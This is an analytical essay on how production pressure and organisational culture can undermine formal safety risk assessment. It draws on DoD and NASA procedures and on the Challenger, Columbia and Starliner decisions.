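# Can Formal Risk Assessment Withstand Incentives and Organisational Culture in Safety Decisions?

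## Formal risk assessment and the pressures on it

A formal risk-assessment process is a written procedure for finding the hazards in an activity, estimating their risk, comparing that risk with a standard and recording who accepts it. Space agencies, armed forces, banks and hospitals use some version of this process, and the larger AI developers now publish their own. It is meant to make people examine the dangers of an activity before they commit to it, and to make somebody answerable for going ahead.

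These organisations also have launch dates, budgets, customers and rivals. Stopping costs money, and assessors often work for the people who would have to pay. Even a well-written procedure can make no difference to what managers decide under these pressures.

### The steps

Suppose an engineer on a satellite project suspects that a fuel valve may stick. She first records the valve as a hazard, which the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines as a real or potential condition that could lead to death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Leathley (2025) warns in *Risk Assessment* that people can easily miss hazards if they have not defined the task clearly.

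Next she estimates how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. The Department of Defense has four grades of severity. "Catastrophic" covers any death and any loss of $10 million or more, while "negligible" covers losses under $100,000 and injuries that cost no working day. Likelihood runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The department prefers measured failure rates, but where nobody has any, the engineer picks the verbal description that fits best. A matrix then combines the two grades into a risk level:

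| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are the 2012 grades. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended edition from September 2023 as current.

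A project can go ahead despite a bad score. The engineer looks for ways to reduce the risk, which the department ranks in order of preference: design the hazard out, alter the design to make failure rarer or milder, add a protective device, add a warning, and, last, rely on signs, training and protective clothing. Before exposing anyone to the hazard, the project must obtain a risk acceptance for whatever risk remains. This is an authorised person's recorded decision to proceed with a known risk. The department defines acceptable risk as the risk that this person is willing to accept without further mitigation, and sets no numerical threshold in that definition. The matrix sorts the risks and affects who has to agree (for "serious" and "high" risks, a representative of the future users must concur), but the decision to proceed is still a matter of judgement.

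The last step is review. If mishap reports later show that the valve sticks more often than the engineer thought, the authorised person has to decide again on the revised risk.

NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) follows much the same pattern, but adds that one individual, rather than a committee, must answer for each decision to accept a risk. When the risk is to people, the official spokesperson for the astronauts or pilots must also consent on their behalf.

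A project that cannot meet a requirement may apply for a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed anyway. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, the parts of the organisation that agreed to a requirement must normally agree to waive it, and the next level of management must be told of the request. NASA does not grant permanent waivers for software, because code written under a waiver may be reused in a later mission.

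Written procedures are often less clear about the burden of proof, which is whether someone must show safety before proceeding or danger before stopping. If nobody has tested a valve in the cold, the missing test is a reason to wait when the project team has to show that the valve is safe, but a reason to go when a doubting engineer has to show that it is dangerous. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, recount that managers demanded that worried engineers show danger on the eve of the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986.

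### Production pressure and organisational culture

Production pressure is pressure to go ahead because of deadlines, costs, revenue or rivals. *Production Pressures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a case in which a clinic's anaesthesiologist called in sick. The staff wanted to keep a scheduled electroconvulsive treatment, so a colleague from the operating rooms stepped in at the last minute. He made an error he had never made before, and the patient needed help with breathing for about half an hour but had no lasting harm. AHRQ's definition of production pressure includes covert as well as open incentives, so a manager can exert it without giving an order.

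Organisational culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions that determine what people report, question and treat as normal. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on safety culture*, draw on Edgar Schein, who described culture as a pattern of assumptions that a group develops while adapting to its environment and then teaches to new members. Glendon and Stanton divide culture into layers of behaviour, attitudes and core values. Anyone can observe behaviour, and a researcher can ask about attitudes, but core values are much harder to identify.

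Deadline pressure rises as a launch date approaches and falls if the customer grants another month, but culture persists after the deadline has gone. A deadline gives a manager a motive to play down a bad test result, while culture affects whether the technician who saw the test thinks it worth mentioning. Senior management can move a deadline in an afternoon, but Glendon and Stanton expect attempts to change a culture quickly from the top to fail, because all the members of an organisation create it together. It is also hard to tell whether such an attempt has worked. Questionnaires mostly capture what Glendon and Stanton call climate, meaning how staff currently see the organisation, and they cite a review of 18 surveys of organisational culture that found serious flaws in every one.

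Over time, incentives and culture can merge. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, quotes the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who listed production pressures among the features of the agency's culture. She called the result the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. Sedlar and colleagues summarise a related argument by Heimann that success creates pressure. An organisation is at first afraid of taking an action that causes an accident. After some years without one, its managers worry more about paying for unnecessary precautions and start to cut them.

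### Three ways to defeat a procedure

The least visible distortion is a skewed input, an estimate, classification or test result that someone shifts towards the wanted answer before the procedure uses it. It is hard to see because the team can still follow every later step correctly. In the matrix above, moving a catastrophic hazard from "remote" to "improbable" turns a serious risk into a medium one, and the users' representative no longer has to concur. "Remote" means "unlikely, but possible", and "improbable" means so unlikely that one may assume it will not happen. A tired engineer with a deadline could choose "improbable" in good faith.

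*Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, collects 26 case examples of good and bad practice. One pitfall it identifies, according to a summary in JOIFF's *Incident Report*, a bulletin for industrial emergency services, is carrying out an assessment to justify a decision that someone has already made. Another is doing nothing with the results.

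That second pitfall is a mild case of an overruled finding, in which the procedure produces an unfavourable result and the decision-makers set it aside. They may think the analysts are too pessimistic or the mission is worth the danger. An investigator can at least find both the documented result and the decision that went against it.

A rewritten rule is a standard or commitment that an organisation loosens when it would have forced a costly decision. This is the hardest of the three to judge from outside, because some standards really are too strict, and engineers can learn things that justify changing them. Timing is the best clue. Relaxing a limit in the week a product fails it needs much more explanation than relaxing it a year before anyone has a result to compare with it, which is ordinary maintenance. NASA tries to prevent rewritten rules by treating any waiver or loosened requirement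 that affects safety as a risk acceptance, which requires the same signatures. The same rule covers cancelling a promised test.

A procedure has overridden pressure only if the outcome differs from the one the pressure favoured, as when a launch is delayed or the company pays for a redesign. A completed form does not show this, and neither does a long meeting after which managers do what they had always planned. The meeting may have been sound, since the risk may really have been small, but it does not show that the procedure could have stopped them. A halt is also weak evidence if nobody minded it.

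### A worked example

Suppose a failure would cost $5 billion and a delay to fix the problem would cost $20 million. Assume for simplicity that the fix works completely. The expected loss from going ahead is the probability of failure multiplied by $5 billion. Waiting is right whenever this exceeds $20 million, so the break-even probability is 1 in 250.

With an honest risk estimate of 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50 million and the organisation should wait, even for an imperfect fix, so long as it removes more than 40 per cent of the risk. If someone instead claims a risk of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $50,000 and the project proceeds. The claim is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but any auditor would pass the arithmetic. A much smaller error would also reverse the decision. Any figure below 1 in 250 does so, which means an error of only two and a half times is enough, and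 honest experts could easily differ by that much about a rare failure with little data behind it.

Even with the accurate estimate, a manager may proceed when the organisation would be better off waiting. If her budget carries the whole cost of the delay but she would personally bear only a tenth of the loss from a failure, her expected cost is $5 million for proceeding and $20 million for waiting, so she proceeds. Her break-even point is a risk of 1 in 25, while the organisation's is 1 in 250, so their interests conflict at every risk between the two. Better analysis does not help here, because she already has the right figure and overrules it.

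Rewriting the rule has the same effect. A risk of 1 in 100 fails if the project's limit is 1 in 500 but passes if the limit is raised to 1 in 50, even though the expected loss is still $50 million.

The usual remedy is to give a veto to someone without a stake in the schedule. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, and sit outside the project's budget and schedule. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* trace the agency's current arrangement to that recommendation. The current power is somewhat weaker than a veto, because when a technical authority refuses to concur, the decision goes up to the next level of management. Escalation does little if those managers want the same launch date, though it helps if they bear more of the loss.

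A veto has two other limits. Its holder can be misled by the claimed risk of 1 in 100,000 unless she has her own data or the staff to check it. She may also refuse too often if she bears none of the cost of delay. Stopping the project when the true risk is 1 in 100,000 would cost $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $50,000. NASA therefore expects its technical authorities to agree that a decision balances safety and mission success against cost and schedule, which guards against needless refusals but allows schedule pressure to influence the decision again.

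### What the evidence can support

Most evidence about these failures comes from disasters. When a spacecraft breaks up, governments appoint commissions that publish thousands of pages. When a review board holds back a launch that would have failed, there is seldom an inquiry, and usually nobody can say whether the launch would have failed. The record therefore contains many procedures that gave way to pressure and few that withstood it, but these proportions are weak evidence of how often each happens.

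If managers ignore a written warning before each of 200 launches and two of those launches fail, the inquiries will find an ignored warning both times. Readers, who will not hear about the other 198 launches, may conclude that ignoring warnings leads to disaster. They would need to know about those 198, and the failure rate among launches that had no warning, to judge how well the warning predicted failure.

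Hindsight makes this worse. Investigators know which valve stuck, so they search the files for memos about that valve, and the one they find seems to have predicted the failure. At the time, it was in a pile with memos about other parts that went on to work.

The research literature has both problems. Sedlar and colleagues found 33 papers on the normalization of deviance in high-risk industries. They classify 13 as conceptual articles, and most of the others start from accidents, incidents or malpractice claims. Only one evaluates an intervention. Production pressure comes up often in these papers, which makes it a plausible cause, but papers based mainly on failures cannot show how often organisations face the same pressure and stop anyway.

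Comparisons within a single case are more informative. When an organisation goes ahead on one occasion and holds back on another, with the same equipment and largely the same staff, its general culture cannot fully explain the difference. Researchers can then examine what differed, such as who held the veto, who had to prove what, and how much the delay would have cost. Several things may have changed at once, particularly after an accident, so the comparison rules out some explanations but does not establish which of the others is right.

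Experiments can provide stronger evidence. If researchers assign a new rule to some organisations at random and leave the rest alone, culture, pressure and luck should be about equal in the two groups, so any sizeable difference in outcomes is probably due to the rule. The researchers count uneventful cases as well as bad ones, and decide what to measure before they know the results. Experiments only work where outcomes are frequent enough to count, as with factory emissions or complications after surgery. Nobody can randomise a few hundred crewed launches, so within-case comparisons are often the best evidence available for the rarest and most expensive failures.

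## NASA's space shuttle: Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with seven people aboard, to faults that its engineers had already seen on earlier flights. Managers had reviewed both faults and decided to keep flying. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had made a hole in its left wing during launch.

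After the Challenger accident, President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reproduces internal memos, damage records and testimony from the people who made the decisions, so readers can trace how reviews dealt with one faulty joint over nine years.

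### How NASA reviewed a launch

NASA graded the shuttle's parts by what would happen if they failed, and recorded the grades in a Critical Items List. The failure of a "Criticality 1" part could by itself destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. A "Criticality 1R" part had the same potential consequences but had a backup. NASA required nearly every shuttle system to survive a single failure, so a Criticality 1 part needed a waiver and a written argument for keeping the design.

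The flight readiness review before each launch had four tiers. Contractors (Level IV) certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Project managers at NASA's field centres (Level III) reviewed those certificates and reported to the programme manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston (Level II). The Associate Administrator for Space Flight (Level I) oversaw the last review about two weeks before launch. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the boosters, which Morton Thiokol made in Utah.

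Marshall also kept a list of open problems. A problem with a critical part counted as a launch constraint until engineers had fixed it or could explain why it would not happen on the next flight. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II.

### The O-rings, flight by flight

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and putty kept hot gas away from them. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water under pressure, expecting the joint to close more tightly, but the joint opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two more memos of protest in 1978 and 1979, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

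NASA nevertheless graded the joint 1R in 1980, although the same list entry included a warning that nobody could verify that the second ring would work as a backup once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum expected pressure. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted Ray's point and changed the grade to Criticality 1. Under the new grade, the joint breached the shuttle's requirements, so NASA had to redesign it or grant a waiver. Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver to let the flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

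The change of grade had little effect on what people thought. Marshall's managers still believed the second ring would work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. Neither the list nor the waiver mentioned that qualification, and some documents tracking the damage still gave the grade as 1R long after the change.

Meanwhile, inspectors were finding damage to the joints of boosters recovered from the sea, both the "field joints" between segments and those at the nozzle.

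| Flight | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a field-joint ring | Did not raise it at the next flight's reviews or enter it in Marshall's problem list |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted that some erosion might occur on later flights |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot past the first ring in two field joints, after a launch at 53°F | Judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
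| 51-B, April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint that had never sealed, and erosion of the second | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Soot past the first ring in two field joints, after a launch at 75°F | Did not raise it at the next flight's Level I review |

Thiokol and NASA had not expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, so any erosion was a departure from the design. After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, a margin of about 5 per cent. Marshall concluded that the problem need not delay future launches. The standard had changed from no erosion to nearly a tenth of an inch, though there was an engineering argument for the change.

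The ring on 51-B lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation assumed the ring would seal, and this one never did. He blamed a leak test run at too low a pressure to reveal a bad ring. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis was so wrong about the nozzle joint, it should be doubted for the field joints too. Mulloy had placed the launch constraint only on the nozzle joint.

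The leak test was part of the problem. Engineers blew air into the joint to check the rings, and raised the pressure because at lower pressure the putty could mask a faulty ring. The stronger blast made holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage or signs of heating rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent after the first increase in pressure, and to 88 per cent after the second. Mulloy agreed in testimony that the test could cause the damage and said this had concerned him.

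Each level of review received less of this information. Mulloy took an 18-page analysis of 51-C, which included a warning that cold made leaks past the first ring more likely, to a review by Marshall's shuttle projects office. For the Level I review on 21 February 1985, Marshall cut the analysis to one chart that left out temperature. The chart listed redundancy as a reason to accept the risk, although NASA had ruled more than two years earlier that the joint was not redundant.

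Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a full briefing in August 1985. They presented the lack of a good second seal in the field joint as the most critical concern, but recommended that flights continue. The Commission concluded that headquarters had heard enough to require a fix before the next launch. Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, said nobody had brought the matter through his office.

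That December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close out problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem while he and his colleagues were still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked why, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called the entry a mistake and said it was why no launch constraint was raised in Challenger's readiness review.

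### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. Thiokol's engineers knew that the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, had produced the worst soot they had seen, and they had test results that suggested a reason. The joint opens within a fraction of a second of ignition, and the ring has to spring back fast enough to fill the gap. In the tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

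Thiokol, Marshall and Kennedy Space Center held a teleconference that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, and the company's booster manager, Joseph Kilminster, supported him. Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at that point Thiokol had in effect vetoed the launch.

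Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, the senior executive present, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching.

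That night the burden of proof reversed. Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready, but Lund told the Rogers Commission that he and his colleagues now found themselves trying to prove to Marshall that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Boisjoly described the same reversal. He had no data for rings in a real joint at such temperatures, and under the usual burden of proof that gap would have been a reason to wait. NASA had not changed any written rule, and Lund said he recognised the switch only several days later.

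The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The managers on the call compared only the flights with damaged field joints. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature seemed to make no difference. When the undamaged flights are included, there was heat damage on all 4 flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance that all four colder flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The higher leak-test pressure explains some of the damage, but among the 15 flights whose field joints were tested at that pressure, the chance is still only about 1 in 90. Neither the company nor NASA had made this comparison.

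Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, decided not to report the argument to Level II. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late that night about bad weather in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. He later testified that the seals were a Level III issue that had already been resolved. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said he would not have launched had he known about the 53°F recommendation.

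### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman compared estimates from within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100 per flight, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

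Management's figure of 1 in 100,000 did not come from the flight record, and Feynman cites no calculation that produces it. He quotes the argument for it from a NASA document of February 1985, written for a safety analysis of planetary missions that would carry plutonium power supplies. In it, NASA dismissed the failure rate of uncrewed rockets on the ground that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA also explained that crewed programmes used engineering judgement where others used numerical probabilities, but the engineers themselves judged the risk to be a thousand times higher than management did.

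Feynman preferred the method of Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. The shuttle's later record was much closer to the engineers' figure. Columbia's last flight was the shuttle's 113th and the second to end in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 57. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000, the odds against two losses in that many flights would have been more than a million to one.

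The figure plays no part in the Commission's account of the teleconference, so it is better evidence of management's general confidence than of how anyone decided to launch. The same confidence appears in arguments that did affect launches. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion on 51-C was only a third as deep as a ring could tolerate in a test. Feynman objected that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

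Feynman found a similar shift in the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed a part to run for half as long as two test samples had lasted without failing. When turbine blades began to crack after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds instead of half that, about 690. The programme also stopped treating a crack as a failure and counted only a complete break. This turned the cracks from a safety problem into what Feynman called "merely a maintenance problem". He accepted that the new rule might be safe, but doubted that anyone knew how fast the cracks grew.

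### Did managers trade safety for the schedule?

One explanation of Challenger is that managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead to protect the schedule and the contract. Managers were certainly under pressure. Boisjoly had warned Thiokol in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster work to a competitor if the company did not solve the seal problem soon. Mulloy acknowledged that he may have asked whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April to launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

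Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she developed the idea of the normalization of deviance. She argued that managers and engineers largely followed NASA's rules. Each time damage appeared, they analysed it, found a reason to accept it and put it through the next review, and each safe landing made the last decision look sound. By January 1986 erosion seemed routine, and Thiokol's sudden alarm about temperature seemed weakly supported by comparison.

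Much of the record fits her account. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint himself, and after 51-C he ordered a summary of every known case of erosion. Boisjoly, who fought the launch harder than anyone, had accepted flying in normal conditions because tests showed the second ring could still seal just after ignition. NASA officials told the commission they rejected the engineers' first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. They had an interest in saying so, but Hardy's refusal to launch over Thiokol's objection is harder to explain if he knew the flight was dangerous and wanted to go anyway. None of the principal participants testified that they had believed the joint would fail.

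Vaughan's account, though, overstates how closely NASA followed its rules. Marshall should have told Level II about the launch constraint but did not. Nobody entered the first erosion in the problem list. Officials handled the 1983 waiver outside the board that normally controlled such requirements, although some of its members signed it. For years managers also relied on a backup that they had themselves listed as unreliable. The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a different objection, that Vaughan had mistaken an exercise of power for culture. The final half-hour at Thiokol supports him, since the engineers did not change their minds and their superiors overruled them.

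Each explanation works better for a different period. From 1981 to 1985 the gradual acceptance of damage looks mostly sincere, and money and deadlines help explain why a redesign was always put off. On the night before the launch the pressure was direct: Marshall challenged the contractor, which depended on its business, to justify a delay, and the contractor gave way. The managers could have believed throughout that the risk was small, because production pressure affected how much evidence they demanded before they would stop.

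### Columbia and the foam

The shuttle's large external fuel tank held liquids at hundreds of degrees below zero, so NASA covered it with insulating foam to stop ice from forming. The original specification required the tank to shed no debris that could endanger the vehicle. The heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside only had to withstand an impact of 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US penny dropped from one foot. Debris damaged tiles on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, and technicians replaced more than 300 of them.

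According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris hit the shuttle on every flight, and photographs show foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. In 1986 Aldrich used foam damage as an example when telling the Rogers Commission how well his programme managed risk. After enough safe landings, staff came to see foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work to finish before the next flight. The cracked turbine blades had been reclassified in the same way.

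Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where struts joined the tank to the shuttle. The left ramp lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights that could be checked, including Columbia's last. NASA normally recorded such a loss as an in-flight anomaly, which staff had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. In 1983 staff closed the first of these anomalies by repairing the tiles, without fixing the cause of the foam loss. After a 1992 flight returned with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, one office called the problem an "accepted flight risk" and another said it was not a safety issue. These classifications contradicted each other, because NASA defined an accepted risk as a real threat that managers had decided to tolerate.

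In October 2002, flight STS-112 lost a piece of bipod foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which struck a booster. The specialists who reviewed launch photographs recommended recording the loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss that it knew of. Programme managers refused and asked the tank project to find the cause and report by 5 December, after the next scheduled launch. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. At the readiness review for the flight between STS-112 and Columbia's, managers formally accepted that it was safe to fly with foam losses.

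The schedule may partly explain why the programme did not record the foam loss as an anomaly. NASA had committed to launching Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004, and was anxious to meet that date after large cost overruns on the station. Recording an anomaly would have required the programme to deal with the foam before flying again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Node 2 target encouraged managers to continue. It also thought that they had become conditioned over the years not to see foam as dangerous, so the schedule was probably not the only reason.

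The day after Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, launch film showed that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which earlier analysts had calibrated with projectiles of no more than about 3 cubic inches. This piece was around 400 times that size. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which could have let hot gas burn through the wing during re-entry. The engineers discounted the result because the model had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles and did not allow for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Those reasons were reasonable for small debris, but nobody knew whether they held for a piece this large.

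Photographs of Columbia's wing could have reduced the uncertainty, and the US military might have been able to take them while the shuttle was in orbit. Engineers and other staff made three requests for pictures, but none succeeded. The chair of the mission management team stopped an approach to the Department of Defense after failing to find anyone with a formal requirement for the images, and she did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. Those engineers then had to show a "mandatory" need for pictures before they could have them, although they wanted the pictures to find out whether there was a need. As with Thiokol in 1986, the people with doubts were expected to prove danger but lacked evidence that might have shown it.

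Managers also assumed that nothing could have saved the crew if the wing had a hole in it. The board worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought them home, so the refusals may have denied the astronauts a chance to survive.

### What happened to the reforms

NASA had made many changes after Challenger. It redesigned the booster joint, which took 32 months, and stopped using the shuttle to launch private satellites. It also moved control of the shuttle programme from Johnson Space Center to headquarters to make it harder for a field centre to leave a problem unreported. The Rogers Commission had found that no system ensured that all levels of management considered launch constraints and waivers.

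By 2003 the redesigned joint had flown for more than fourteen years, but NASA had returned control of the programme to Johnson in 1996. The new headquarters safety office still existed, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had never given it the direct authority over safety throughout the agency that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

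The Rogers Commission called NASA's safety organisation "silent" in 1986, and the Columbia board later reached the same verdict. During Columbia's last flight, safety staff attended meetings about the foam but did not press for images or challenge the managers' conclusions. They were part of the process but lacked the independence to make much use of their role. The board contrasted this weakness with the US Navy's submarine safety programme.

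Budget cuts and the commitment to build the space station had also brought back schedule pressure. The shuttle programme lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power over the decade before the accident, and every late launch now delayed the station as well. NASA still grounded the fleet for a month or more on three occasions because of technical problems, but it went on planning as if the shuttle would be ready at or near whatever date managers set. In September 2001 a senior official told Congress that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

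The board thought the old practices had returned because NASA had changed its organisation more than its culture. The agency still drew great confidence from the moon landings, and its staff resisted changes that came from outside. This explanation is plausible, but culture is hard to separate from the other causes. Whatever anyone at NASA believed, the safety staff lacked authority and the budget had shrunk. The independent technical authority that the board recommended would at least address the first of these problems. The board expected resistance to its recommendations inside NASA. In 2024, NASA had to make a difficult decision under the new arrangements when Boeing's Starliner capsule developed faults in orbit.

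## NASA and Boeing's Starliner, 2024: the launch and the return

On 5 June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, whose thrusters had failed on both of its earlier test flights. Eleven weeks later NASA decided not to bring them home in it because of concerns about the thrusters, although Boeing was convinced that the capsule could return them safely.

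### Accepting the thruster risk

After retiring the shuttle in 2011, NASA relied on Russian spacecraft to carry its crews. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts for two new capsules, worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. It wanted two designs so it could keep flying if problems grounded one, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020. Starliner fell years behind, and Boeing had to cover most of the extra costs, which passed $2 billion in 2025.

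Starliner manoeuvres with small thrusters, many of them in a service module attached behind the crew's cabin. Engineers qualify a thruster by testing it in the conditions it will meet in flight. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that these thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. Thrusters failed on that flight and again on a second uncrewed flight in 2022.

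NASA and Boeing did not settle the question of heat after either failure. Their joint team, set up after the 2019 flight, had to examine what NASA listed as the three main faults: two software errors and a loss of radio contact. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that investigations of the two flights often stopped short of the direct cause, with investigators either fixing the symptom or accepting the failure as an "unexplained anomaly". Closing a problem this way takes it off the list of open items but does not make it less likely to recur, as happened with the O-rings before Challenger's last flight.

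NASA then formally accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight. The team that later investigated the mission concluded that NASA had done so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", and had misjudged how severe the risk was. Officials therefore relied on a milder estimate of the hazard than the tests had indicated. The published findings do not show that anyone skewed the estimate on purpose. Both empty capsules had landed safely, which may have made the failures look tolerable.

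Starliner had another known weakness besides thruster heating. The system that fires to drop the capsule out of orbit did not meet NASA's requirement that it keep working after any two failures. The flaw dated from early in the design, but engineers found it only while preparing for the crewed launch, according to SpaceQ (2026).

The schedule probably made a thorough fix harder to propose. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Engineers cannot usually redesign and requalify a valve in six months, so for most of that period, proposing a redesign would have meant postponing a launch that seemed close. The full five years would have been enough time to do the work. The investigators wrote that being so close to launch for so long restricted efforts to reduce risk and wore people out.

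### The summer at the space station

As Starliner approached the station on 6 June, five of its 28 service-module thrusters failed, and for a time it could not move forward to dock. The crew and flight controllers restarted four of them and completed the docking. Helium, which pressurises the propulsion system, also leaked from seven of the service module's eight manifolds. Investigators thought the thrusters had most probably failed because propellant had partly vaporised and Teflon parts in the valves had bulged, restricting the flow.

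Over the following weeks, engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground, using more than 1,000 pulses to imitate the trip from launch to docking, then simulating five returns. According to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024), they added longer and more frequent pulses to get closer to the temperatures of the real flight. Boeing's engineers argued that they now knew enough to rule out failures on the way home, but not all of NASA's engineers agreed. *Boeing And NASA Simply Cannot Get Their Act Together On Starliner* (Cowing, 2024) quotes an Ars Technica report that the programme's control board met in early August without reaching agreement.

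After the control board, NASA planned to hold a readiness review at which the agency's leaders would decide how to bring the crew home. The chief engineer, the chief of safety, and the chief health and medical officer also had a say as technical authorities, and each had staff working inside the Starliner teams. Russ DeLoach, the safety chief, said at a briefing on 14 August that shuttle programme managers had been able to make decisions almost unilaterally. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions*, he was determined to combat "organizational silence", and making room for dissent was one reason the decision was taking so long. NASA also held independent reviews with propulsion experts from across the agency.

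On 24 August Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, announced that Starliner would return without its crew. The senior officials unanimously supported the decision, and the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office that manages Starliner and Dragon, had recommended it, according to Supercluster's *Astronauts Will Return Home on Dragon After Starliner Mission Fails*. NASA (2024) explained that "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. Steve Stich, the programme's manager, said he thought "we would have taken a different course of action" with an accurate prediction of how the thrusters would behave, according to Live Science's *Boeing Starliner will return from space without a crew*.

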